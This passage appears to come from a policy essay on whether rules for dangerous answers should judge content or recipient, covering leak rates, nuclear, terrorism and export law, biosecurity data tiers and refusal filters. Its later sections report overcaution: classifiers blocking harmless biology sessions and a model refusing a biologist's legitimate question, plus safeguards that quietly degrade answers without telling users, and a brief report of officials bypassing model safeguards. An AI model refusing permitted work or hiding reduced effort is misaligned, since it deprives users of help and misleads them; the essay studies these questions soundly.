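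Even published research spreads slowly by some measures. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan used citations to track how scientific ideas moved through the American economy. The most common delay was about three years between universities and 3.3 years between companies. This is only weak evidence that a dangerous answer would spread slowly, because a citation appears after a reader has done new research and published it, whereas an attacker could be among the first readers and would not publish anything.

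An answerer that tells everyone who asks also makes copying less necessary. A million people can learn the same thing from it without passing it on, and it can tailor the advice to each of them. The slow spread of answers between people is therefore a reason to worry less about a single reply, but a much weaker one when the policy is to give that reply to everyone.

### How long do technical secrets last?

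Refusing to share information matters more if it would otherwise have stayed secret for long. The Defense Science Board (1970), which advised the US Department of Defense, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average. For vital information, it advised against relying on secrecy for more than one year. American and Soviet secrecy had not delayed British or Chinese development of hydrogen weapons for long. The board thought secrecy worked best for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and it saw little benefit in classifying basic research. So a general idea may get out years before the instructions that an unskilled person would need.

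Edwin Mansfield (1985) collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* Rivals typically learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something, and learned within about a year how a new product or process worked in detail. Weapons laboratories should be able to keep secrets longer, because companies have to sell their products and rivals can buy them and take them apart.

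Some secrets last much longer. In *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook on American government secrecy, Arvin Quist quotes Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War. Bush said that the claim that no secret keeps for long "flies in the face of the facts", and gave the example of a method for detecting submarines, which the United States had worked on for years and kept secret to its great benefit in the war. Quist adds that the government had classified some nuclear information for over 40 years. (A document can stay classified after a rival has worked out what is in it, so this may overstate how long the secret lasted.)

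These estimates probably understate how long secrets last, because researchers mostly hear about the ones that got out. But they all come from a time when rivals had to rediscover things without AI. Anthropic and OpenAI, which found weaknesses in cryptography within months of each other, have pointed out that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". Bostrom suggested in 2011 that secrets may leak faster when the leader is further ahead. If so, a superintelligent answerer's secrets would be hard for others to rediscover but unusually likely to leak.

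### How secrets get out

The chance of a leak depends above all on how many people know the secret. In *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to the handbook, Quist estimates from known espionage cases that about one in 100,000 people with a security clearance deliberately gives secrets to a foreign government. If 1,000 people know a secret, the chance that one of them is a spy is about 1%. Quist warns that the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so the chance could be from 0.1% to 10%.

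Quist estimates that carelessness is probably 10 to 100 times as common as disloyalty, and a major source of leaks seems to be colleagues talking about work in places that aren't secure. An answerer that checked only whether recipients meant well would miss most of this danger.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated leak rates from three secrets that insiders exposed: NSA mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study that denied syphilis patients treatment, and bad forensic science at the FBI. The secrets had lasted between 6 and 25 years. The estimated chance that any one person would expose the secret in a given year ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million.

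Grimes concludes that secrets shared by 1,000 people or more quickly fail, but this depends heavily on the leak rate. At the lowest rate, which Grimes chose because it favours the secret-keepers, 1,000 people have only about a 4% chance of a leak in ten years, while at the highest they have about an 89% chance. The cases also involved wrongdoing, which gave honest insiders a reason to speak out, whereas an honest person who learns how to cause a disaster has a reason to keep quiet.

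A later version of the model, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, assumes leaks are independent events. The leak of the PHP flaws in October 2026 suggests they often aren't. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. But two days before the planned announcement, the news came out in several places at once. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, lists an anonymous forum post, a screenshot of an attack tool and a short video. A security firm then publicly confirmed the flaws, and the PHP team released its fixes a day early.

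Not everyone involved meant to break a confidence. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* describes someone who heard about the flaws from a contact and posted a warning to help others, without knowing about the embargo. The software company Chainguard knowingly released fixes early, and its chief executive cited reports that attackers were already using the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that the decision was wrong.

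Bostrom and colleagues call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each release a secret, and they judge the risks differently, someone will probably release it even if nearly all of them think that would be unwise. A recipient's good intentions offer little protection, because the person who releases the secret may believe it will help.

Still, a leak may not contain the whole answer. Daubois says that the rumours about PHP were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details, and that they left out the temporary measure that would have helped. The rumours alerted both attackers and defenders to the flaws but didn't give defenders a way to protect themselves.

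### When the first recipient stops mattering

An answer can be treated as hazardous in itself when it requires little of its user, is easy to copy, and spreads faster than anyone can prepare a defence. Almost anyone who learned it could use it, and it would reach someone who wanted to before a defence was ready. The secret of easy nukes meets all three conditions. It would be harmless in a world without batteries, so its hazard still depends on context. But that context is the same for every recipient, and an answerer could safely treat the hazard as a property of the information.

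The weaknesses in cryptography meet only some of the conditions. A description of the attack would be easy to copy, but using it may take enormous computing power, and most owners can replace the vulnerable systems if they have time.

If using an answer takes a lot of skill and equipment, the first recipient can matter more than everyone else combined. Suppose the solution to an obscure laboratory problem would interest only 1,000 other people, each with a one in a billion chance of using it to cause a disease outbreak or other disaster. If all of them learned it, the combined chance of disaster would be about one in a million. But if the person asking already has the laboratory, the skill and a motive, the chance might be one in a hundred. Refusing that person would remove nearly all the danger, even if the answerer told the other 1,000, as long as none of them passed it on.

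## Do existing rules judge the information or the recipient?

Some laws restrict a whole category of information for everyone, while others restrict it only for people likely to misuse it. Under the second kind, teaching the same material can be legal or criminal depending on what the teacher knows about the student. Even under the first kind, the recipient usually matters, often in a defence or in a judge's estimate of the danger.

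### Secret from the moment it exists

The US Atomic Energy Act comes closest to a rule based only on content. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that in 1946 Congress continued the strict wartime controls on information about atomic bombs. The 1954 version of the Act defines "Restricted Data" as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. An encyclopedia article, *Restricted Data*, explains that people have read "all data" to mean that atomic information is "born classified", so a weapon design that a private citizen works out at home is secret even if no official has seen it.

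The provision that the government used in its best-known case applies to anyone who discloses Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that somebody will use it to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. So the subject matter decides what is secret, but whether disclosing it violates this provision also depends on what the speaker could expect the recipients to do.

*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) began when The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about the hydrogen bomb. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical parts. The judge, Robert Warren, asked whether the article was a do-it-yourself guide and answered "Probably not", because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of resourceful scientists. But he thought it might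 let "a medium size nation" build one faster by helping it avoid some failed approaches. Warren was judging the article by its use to a reference recipient, a country that had nearly everything it needed except a few concepts.

Warren also compared the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights, but people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. If he wrongly let it publish, the result could be nuclear war. He called this the "disparity of risk". The same asymmetry makes a wrong answer harder to correct than a wrong refusal. In both cases it is an incomplete guide to action, because a large enough imagined disaster will outweigh any amount of free speech unless somebody also estimates how likely the disaster is.

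The injunction lasted about six months. After a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979. Five countries had hydrogen bombs at the time, and only India and North Korea have since said they tested one. This suggests that industry and materials were a bigger obstacle than the ideas in the article, although nobody can say how much the article helped anyone.

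### Harmless items that become secret together

Morland's defenders said that his facts were already public. The government replied that it could restrict even public information if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous. Warren found that some of the article's concepts were not public, so he did not have to rely on this claim alone. But he also gave weight to the skill that went into assembling the article, since Morland had to recognise which facts were relevant and ask the right questions. He mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Hardly any of the millions of people who could have seen that photograph could have done the calculation.

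The theory of leakage cannot account for this skill because it models every recipient as an ideal reasoner. Warren's view more accurately describes how real readers behave.

American secrecy rules contain a general version of the government's argument, called classification by compilation. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship". That association or relationship must meet the order's standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it.

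Suppose one document gives the jeweller's delivery days, another the guard's holidays, and a third the alarm company's maintenance dates. Each is dull by itself, but a thief with all three knows which night to break in. The two strings in Dwork's proof about databases are an extreme case of the same effect.

Classification by compilation is still a rule about content, because officials classify the collection rather than its reader. But it exists because an item's danger depends on what else the reader has. Nobody can apply it thoroughly by checking items one at a time or by listing the dangerous combinations in advance, since 100 items make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Officials manage because they mostly review collections that someone has already put together. An answerer may give out the items separately over many conversations, a problem discussed in the next section.

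### Documents that call for an explanation

British law restricts possession of some information based on its content. *Terrorism Act 2000, Section 58* (2000) makes it an offence to collect or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to somebody committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such information online, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant had a terrorist purpose, but a "reasonable excuse", which can include journalism and academic research, is a defence.

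The difficulty is that terrorists find ordinary things useful. When the Court of Appeal raised this in *K v R* (2008), usually cited as *R v K*, the prosecutor replied that even an A to Z street atlas of London would count if its owner meant to give it to a terrorist who needed to find a target. The court disagreed and held that the information itself must be such that it "calls for an explanation". Prosecutors may use outside evidence to show what a document is, for instance that a page of symbols is a code, but not to show that somebody intended an innocuous document for terrorism.

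So far the test concerns the text, but the recipient's purpose matters when he offers an excuse. The Court of Appeal held that any purpose other than terrorism was a reasonable excuse, even an illegal one. A year later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overruled it on this point in *R v G; R v J [2009] UKHL 13*. G said that he had collected the material to "wind up" prison officers, and the Lords held that this was an explanation but not a reasonable excuse. The European Court of Human Rights' *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011) quotes their main example, a man who has details of the security system at the Home Secretary's house. Under the earlier ruling, a jury would have had to acquit him if he proved that he was only planning to steal her jewellery.

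After R v G, a jury decides whether the excuse is objectively reasonable. The judge may draw the jury's attention to the defendant's age, background, associates and way of life. These are facts about the recipient, so two people with identical files can get different verdicts. Jobe, the defendant called J in the House of Lords, complained to the European court that nobody could know in advance what a jury would accept. The court rejected the complaint and said some uncertainty was unavoidable with a new offence. The criticism has continued, and *(Un)reasonable excuses* (Dinesson, 2022) argues for reforming the section, with particular attention to how courts have treated autistic defendants.

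Courts have also struggled to decide the first step from the text alone. *R v AY* (2010) describes the test as whether a document is of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person". In *Amjad, R v* (2016), the defendant had a handwritten list of fitness exercises, headed as minimum training for a mujahid, or Islamic fighter. He said he had got it from someone at a sports centre when he was trying to lose weight. The police found a nearly identical list online, in a guide to guerrilla war attributed to a man whom Wikipedia described as a terrorist. The Court of Appeal upheld the defendant's conviction and said the prosecution could use the similarity to distinguish his list from "an innocuous map or timetable or fitness regime".

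This is hard to reconcile with R v K. The heading gave prosecutors a starting point, but a terrorist's recommendation doesn't make sit-ups more useful to other terrorists. The online match is better evidence of where the list came from, and perhaps of its owner's sympathies, than of its usefulness. The court kept the content test in name but relied heavily on the list's origin.

Parliament set a different test for people who pass information on. Section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which the judges in R v K contrasted with section 58, covers giving, selling or sending terrorist publications. It requires a jury to consider the circumstances at the time as well as the contents. An answerer gives information out, so section 2 is a closer comparison than section 58.

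### What the teacher knows about the pupil

American law on bomb-making instructions focuses on what the recipient plans to do with them. The statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p) in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, creates two offences. The first is to teach someone to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information about how to do so, with the intent that somebody use it for a federal crime of violence. The second is to teach or inform a person "knowing that such person intends" to use it for such a crime. The same chemistry lecture could therefore be legal or criminal, depending on what the teacher intends or knows about a student's plans.

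Congress took four years to settle on this wording. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), somebody posted a recipe for a similar bomb online within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The Senate passed a ban a few weeks later, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a request for a study. The Justice Department reported in 1997 that anyone could easily find detailed instructions in reference books, underground publications and on the internet, and that criminals had probably relied on them. But the First Amendment would severely limit any general ban, because the government usually may not punish people for publishing true information they obtained lawfully.

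The Senate's 1995 text applied to anyone who "intends or knows" that somebody will use the information for a crime. That could have covered a textbook publisher, who can be fairly sure that one of many readers will misuse the book. The Justice Department recommended requiring knowledge that "a particular recipient" has criminal plans, and Congress adopted this in 1999.

The change protects publishers, but it would also protect almost everything done by a system that answers questions from the public. If one user in a million wants to build a bomb, a company with a billion users can be nearly certain that it serves about a thousand such people, though it may not know who any of them are. Under a rule like this, its system could answer any of them who didn't reveal their plans. The rule suits a human teacher with a dozen pupils better, because a teacher who knows nothing about the pupils' plans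 probably has no dangerous ones in the class.

The same part of the code is much stricter about explosives themselves. Dealers need a licence, must record each buyer's identity and stated purpose, and may not knowingly supply people under 21, people with serious criminal convictions or most foreigners. Congress required checks on recipients before they could get materials, but for information it relied on punishing the guilty afterwards. Free speech is one reason for the difference. Another is that a buyer turned away by one dealer still has to find explosives elsewhere, while a reader without a licence could borrow the book.

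### Volokh's objections to each test

The law professor Eugene Volokh has made the most thorough comparison of these tests. He defined "crime-facilitating speech" as any communication that, "intentionally or not", conveys information that makes it easier or safer for some listeners to commit crimes or other wrongs, or to get away with them (Stanford CIS 2004, a notice for one of his talks). This category overlaps heavily with information that enables harm in Bostrom's sense. It is wide enough to include textbooks, realistic thrillers, descriptions of software flaws and a newspaper's report of a witness's name (Volokh 2005, *Crime-Facilitating Speech*).

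A law can ban the disclosure of information that has hardly any lawful use. Some American states prohibit disclosing computer passwords without permission, and the combination to a jeweller's safe is similar information. Such a rule is easy to follow and burdens honest people little. But it covers very few kinds of information, since a method is nearly always more widely useful than a password. Volokh cites a case in which a federal appeals court refused to stop the publication of manuals for making keys from the serial numbers printed on certain locks. A burglar could use such a manual, but so could a locksmith whose customer had lost a key.

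A second option is to ask what the speaker knew. Anyone who publishes widely knows that some reader will do harm, a problem Congress ran into. A court will condemn many useful books if it counts this general knowledge, but will hardly ever condemn a publication if it requires knowledge of a particular person.

A third approach is to ask what the speaker wanted. People who hope to cause a crime seem more blameworthy than people who only foresee one, and a test of purpose protects honest authors. But two identical web pages help a criminal equally, whatever their authors hoped for. Purpose is also hard to prove, and Volokh warns against guessing at it, since a jury might infer it from an author's politics. He mentions a man convicted for revealing a security flaw. In 2003 the American government asked an appeals court to reverse the conviction, conceding it had not shown that the man meant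 to help attackers rather than to get the flaw fixed.

A purpose test is even less useful for an honest answerer. Because the answerer doesn't intend to help criminals, every answer it gave would pass, including the harmful ones.

Volokh concludes that crime-facilitating speech should generally be protected, with three narrow exceptions. The first, as Freedom to Tinker's *Recommended Reading* summarises it, is speech to a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use it for a crime. The second is information with almost no lawful use. The third is information that could cause extraordinarily severe harm, such as a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has lawful uses. The first exception depends on the recipient, the second on the content, and the third on how severe the harm could be. The third covers cases like Bostrom's easy nukes.

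### Exports, nationality and the order of June 2026

The US Export Administration Regulations take into account the item, its recipient and its intended use. They begin with a list of controlled goods and technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence then depends on the destination, the user and the use. An item that normally needs no licence may need one if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it for chemical or biological weapons. Exporters also count as knowing if they are aware that this use is highly probable, and they cannot protect themselves by deliberately not asking.

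The rules also cover conversations. Telling a foreign national about controlled technology counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same laboratory in the United States. An engineer may therefore need a licence to explain a process to one colleague but not to another. Published information is generally exempt.

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. By 13 June Anthropic had taken both offline to comply with a directive meant to prevent foreign nationals from using them (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness"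 in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The order distinguished between recipients but in effect cut off all of them, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Nationality is also a poor guide to intentions. If the worry was that people could bypass the safeguards, a hostile American could do so as easily as anyone else, while the order covered security researchers working for allied governments. Officials may have chosen export controls mainly because they could impose them within days, whereas a new law would have taken months.

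### Five levels of biological data

One proposal for biology uses the content of data to decide how closely to examine the recipient. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts newly created data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type might help an AI model learn dangerous things about viruses. It cites early evidence that models trained without certain virus data do worse on tasks involving those viruses.

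| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main check on users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of concern (the vast majority of biological data) | None required |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | How animal viruses spread to new hosts or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
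| 4 | How potential pandemic viruses could become worse than known forms | Screening in advance |

Honest researchers could use even the most sensitive data, sometimes by sending their programs to a secure computer instead of downloading it. The data's level therefore determines how much a user has to prove.

Bloomfield and colleagues give a good reason for starting with data types. They want rules that leave "little room for local, subjective decisions", so that similar cases get similar treatment. Scientists have complained that committees controlling access to human genetic data take months to decide and sometimes seem arbitrary. The proposal would therefore have an independent board write the rules, and would guarantee researchers a prompt decision and the right to appeal.

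Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", but for now their own levels use the same phrase, covering data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They intend the board to replace this wording with specific lists. Even precise lists would need regular revision because, as they concede, future models might learn the same things from less sensitive data, which would then be more dangerous even though the data had not changed.

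The proposed restrictions also depend on circumstances, so the same data could be restricted and later made public. Governments would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, when doctors and vaccine makers need the data immediately.

Stephen Turner (2026) doubts that anyone could do this quickly enough. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, he imagines the rule applying in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, researchers around the world were studying how the virus enters cells, and vaccine companies were choosing their designs. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March. Turner thinks levels 3 and 4 might have covered much of this early research.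 If so, a panel would have had to decide whether to release it at a time when no one knew how bad the outbreak would be and the panel itself might not yet have met.

Restricted data would still have been available to approved scientists, so vaccine work need not have stopped. But approvals take time, and in January 2020 nobody could have listed all the laboratories that would soon have something to contribute. One remedy would be to lift restrictions automatically when health authorities report a new human disease, and to let the panel restore them later. That would delay restrictions instead of access, but it would release some dangerous data after false alarms, and restoring restrictions would not recall the copies. The Atomic Energy Act has the same limitation, since officials can return declassified information to the Restricted Data category (CustomsMobile reproduces the provision) but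 cannot undo what readers have already learned.

### What AI companies measure

AI companies define their risk thresholds partly by who a model could help. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework puts a model in its "High" category for biology and chemistry if it gives novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats. The "Critical" category includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's 2026 thresholds are similar. The lower one covers significant help to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, in making and using known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one covers help to more capable groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources, towards weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes.

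These are reference recipients, and neither company could define its thresholds by topic alone, because a model that recites a virology textbook and one that guides a beginner through a project both discuss virology. OpenAI also compares a model's help with a fixed baseline, which is what people could do with the tools of 2021. If the baseline moved forward with technology, each new model would seem to add little to the last one, and many small improvements could greatly increase what novices can do without any model crossing the threshold.

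A lone specialist stuck on one hard problem fits neither company's descriptions well, because such a person is not a novice, may lack a team, and may be working on a known threat rather than a new one. As the uplift evidence suggested, a single answer may matter most to this kind of recipient.

The thresholds also classify whole models, and companies apply the resulting safeguards to nearly everyone, with trusted access programmes as the main exception. The thresholds are usually based on a hypothetical recipient rather than the person asking, so a model may refuse a virologist because it could help a novice.

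### Why legislators choose different tests

Whether a rule judges the information or the recipient depends largely on when the decision is made. A judge asked to stop a publication has to act before anyone has read it, and can examine the text but not its future readers. A jury at a criminal trial can hear about the defendant's friends, purchases and plans. It therefore makes sense for advance controls to rely on content, and for criminal law to rely more on purpose and knowledge. An answerer has to decide in advance, with the text and perhaps a little information about the user, so its position is closer to Warren's than to the jury's.

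The size of the possible harm matters too. Congress let bomb recipes stay in libraries because many people have legitimate uses for explosives and a single bomb does limited damage. It was far less willing to take that risk with information about nuclear weapons. The bomb recipes were also already widely available, so a ban would have mostly inconvenienced honest readers.

Legislators also like tests that officials can apply. Nationality, a licence and a data type are easier to verify than a wish to hurt people and leave less room for prejudice or favouritism, though these advantages do not make them accurate tests. The table applies the main idea behind four of these rules to the jeweller's safe and shows whether an answerer following each one would give out the combination.

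| Rule modelled on | The jeweller | A thief who lies | A thief who admits his plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Only with official clearance | Only with official clearance | Only with official clearance |
| June 2026 export order | Unless he is foreign | Unless he is foreign | Unless he is foreign |
| Section 58 | Yes, once he explains | Yes, if his story convinces | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Yes | Yes | No |

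The first two rules apply equally to the jeweller and the thief. The other two stop a thief who tells the truth, but one who lies convincingly gets the combination under either unless somebody checks his story.

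## Is a fixed content filter on a superintelligent answerer incoherent?

A fixed content filter blocks or allows an answer by its text or topic alone, for everyone and at all times. Like the rule modelled on Restricted Data, it treats the jeweller and the thief alike. If the danger of an answer depends largely on who hears it, such a filter can seem incoherent as well as unfair. The argument goes like this:

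1. How dangerous an answer is depends on the recipient and the context as well as on its text.
2. A fixed content filter takes only the text into account.
3. It must therefore treat some dangerous cases and some harmless ones in the same way.
4. A rule for preventing harm should treat dangerous and harmless cases differently.
5. A fixed content filter is therefore incoherent.

Wybitul supplies most of the premises. A request is in the "grey zone" if its wording fits both harmless and harmful purposes. Wybitul argues that a system that judges only content has to decide such requests arbitrarily, so it refuses some legitimate users and helps some dangerous ones. Wybitul concludes that companies should check who is asking, which is a milder conclusion than the one above.

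The weak point is the step from 4 to 5. A smoke alarm treats burnt toast and a burning sofa alike because it detects only smoke, which makes it limited but not incoherent.

People who call a filter incoherent could be making any of three complaints, which need separate answers. They could mean that it tracks no real property, because the danger isn't in the text. They could mean that it is bound to make mistakes, refusing some jewellers and helping some thieves. Or they could mean that it defeats its own purpose by leaving people in more danger than they would face without it.

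### One decision for everyone who asks

Suppose many people ask the same question. A share p of them would use the answer to cause harm H, and each of the others would gain a benefit B. A filter that cannot tell them apart has to answer all of them or none. Answering does an average of pH in harm and (1 − p)B in good for each person who asks, so the filter should refuse exactly when

pH > (1 − p)B

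H counts only the harm that the answer adds to the baseline, and B includes benefits to other people, such as the patients of a doctor who asks. If p is 1 in 100,000, refusing is the better choice only when H is at least about 100,000 times B.

Suppose people ask about a weak point in a common make of safe. Most of them own or repair these safes, and the answer is worth $10 to each on average. One in 100,000 is a burglar.

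| Harm one burglar would do | Expected harm per asker | Better decision | Cost per asker of not knowing who is asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $2 | Answer | $2 |
| $1 million | $10 | Almost a tie | $10 |
| $10 billion | $100,000 | Refuse | $10 |

No jeweller's safe holds $10 billion, but a disease outbreak could easily cost that much. The last column shows how much the filter loses compared with an ideal one that refuses the burglar and answers everyone else. That loss never exceeds $10, because the filter can always refuse everybody. So even when the possible harm is enormous, finding out who is asking is worth at most the benefit that honest people would lose if everyone were refused. That benefit may be small for a question about safes and very large for a question about vaccines.

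*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, gives similar advice. It suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and looking for the best response to all of them. It describes the model's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". According to the document, some tasks are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one user in a million could use them to do harm. Others are fine even if most of the people asking intend harm, because the harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

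The calculation shows that the filter does track a real property, contrary to the complaint. That property is the average danger of answering everyone who would send those words. Similarly, an insurer who charges young drivers more is tracking their average risk, which is real even though it doesn't describe any particular driver.

But the average can change while the words stay the same. H falls if the safe's manufacturer replaces the faulty part, and p rises if burglars hear about the fault and start asking. A filter that nobody updates will therefore gradually stop matching the danger it is supposed to track. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by the AI security company Irregular, suggests refusing to write attack code for a software flaw that has just become public, but allowing it for older flaws that most systems have already patched. A company could apply that rule without knowing anything about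 the user.

A request's wording also gives some information about p. Askell and colleagues think it is probably fine to explain which household chemicals people shouldn't combine, but that a request for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases calls for more hesitation. Curious and cautious people are more likely to ask for the explanation than for the instructions, so a filter can partly separate them from other askers by text alone.

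The complaint about mistakes in both directions is correct, but only for the filter as a whole. On any single question, the filter either refuses the honest askers or helps the burglars. Over many questions it will do both, as Irregular says any refusal policy must. But Wybitul's word "arbitrary" goes too far, because one mistake usually does much more harm than the other, and where the harms are about equal, it matters little which mistake the filter makes. The harder problem is that somebody has to estimate p and H, and for rare disasters those estimates are often little better than guesses.

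So the filter is coherent but coarse. Even where the stakes are high enough to justify refusing, honest people lose the benefit of the answer.

### The case for ignoring who is asking

Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive carefully is a standard that a court applies to the circumstances. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules suit situations that come up often. A public answerer gets the same questions constantly, which favours rules, but an AI can apply a standard to each question with very little work, so this advantage matters less than it would in a court.

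The better arguments for rules are about trust. Askell and colleagues say that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* adds that rules make a model's actions easier to test. An auditor can send a fixed filter the same question from a hundred accounts and expect the same result, but would need a hundred realistic users if the result depended on the user.

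Users also can't get past a fixed filter by lying about who they are, because a burglar who claims to be a locksmith gets the same reply as one who doesn't. Nor does the filter require keeping records about users. Wybitul, who favours checking users, concedes that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, since rules can't anticipate every situation. They think rules make the most sense when mistakes would do severe harm, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. All three conditions hold for help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The constitution says to refuse that help even to a user who is probably doing vaccine research. The pooling calculation gives the same result when H is very large.

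Real filters have these virtues only in part. Many are classifiers rather than lists. These are smaller AI systems trained to recognise forbidden content, and their behaviour can be hard to predict. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, reports that in one week Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genetics of disease-causing viruses. This is one user's experience, but a predictable rule would produce the opposite result.

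Companies can also hide their filters. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it announced that one set of safeguards would make the model less effective without notice to the user (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users can't challenge a restriction they don't know about, so hidden filters can't be defended on the grounds that rules are open to inspection.

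Standards can be fairly transparent. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* argues that the constitution contributes to accountability even though many parts are broad principles. The constitution defines its terms, ranks its priorities and gives many examples, so an outsider can at least argue that a particular refusal was wrong.

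### How often do filters refuse honest people?

Companies publish some figures, but in units that are hard to compare. Wybitul cites a figure of around 0.5% for queries wrongly refused by Constitutional Classifiers, an Anthropic system from 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified blocks, and a session can contain many queries.

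Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most of the people affected would be harmless. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes sessions that stopped midway through harmless work. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology blocks by about 85% in its tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic, 2026). The new classifier still blocks professional research in areas such as virology and toxicology, along with a "safety margin" of questions that are very likely harmless.

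Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from a policy change that lets people use the model to find software flaws, but not to write attacks that exploit them. Neither announcement gives the share of harmful requests that get through, so they don't show how much safety, if any, the company gave up.

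When attackers are rare, even a filter with a low rate of wrongful refusal stops mostly honest people. Suppose an answerer receives a million questions and one in 100,000 comes from an attacker. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.5% of honest questions turns away about 5,000 honest people to stop at most ten attackers. If it stops all ten, it is worth having as long as each attack would do more than about 500 times the harm of a wrongful refusal. Without a filter, the only way to stop all ten would be to refuse every question, which would be worthwhile only if each attack did more than about 100,000 times the harm of a wrongful refusal. The filter is therefore far better than a blanket ban, even though it uses no information about who is asking.

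How much each honest person loses also depends on what they get instead. When the classifier blocks a biology question, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 5, an older and less capable model, so the user loses only the difference between the two answers. With a superintelligent answerer, the user may be asking because weaker models can't give the answer they need, so a fallback model might not help them at all.

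Honest users whom one model refuses can sometimes get an answer from another. bede.im describes a molecular biologist's question about preparing patient samples so that a laboratory can identify the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but Opus 5 and four models with downloadable weights all answered. The biologist scored the answers from two of the downloadable models at 85% and the one from Opus 5 at 75%, and one of the best answers cost five cents. This is only one question, but it shows that when good alternatives exist, a refusal does little to inconvenience an honest user or hinder an attacker.

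Anthropic says the alternative to Fable 5's very broad biology block was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Compared with a delay, the block helped everyone who wanted to use the model for something other than biology, and it left biologists no worse off.

### Filters that judge how specific an answer is

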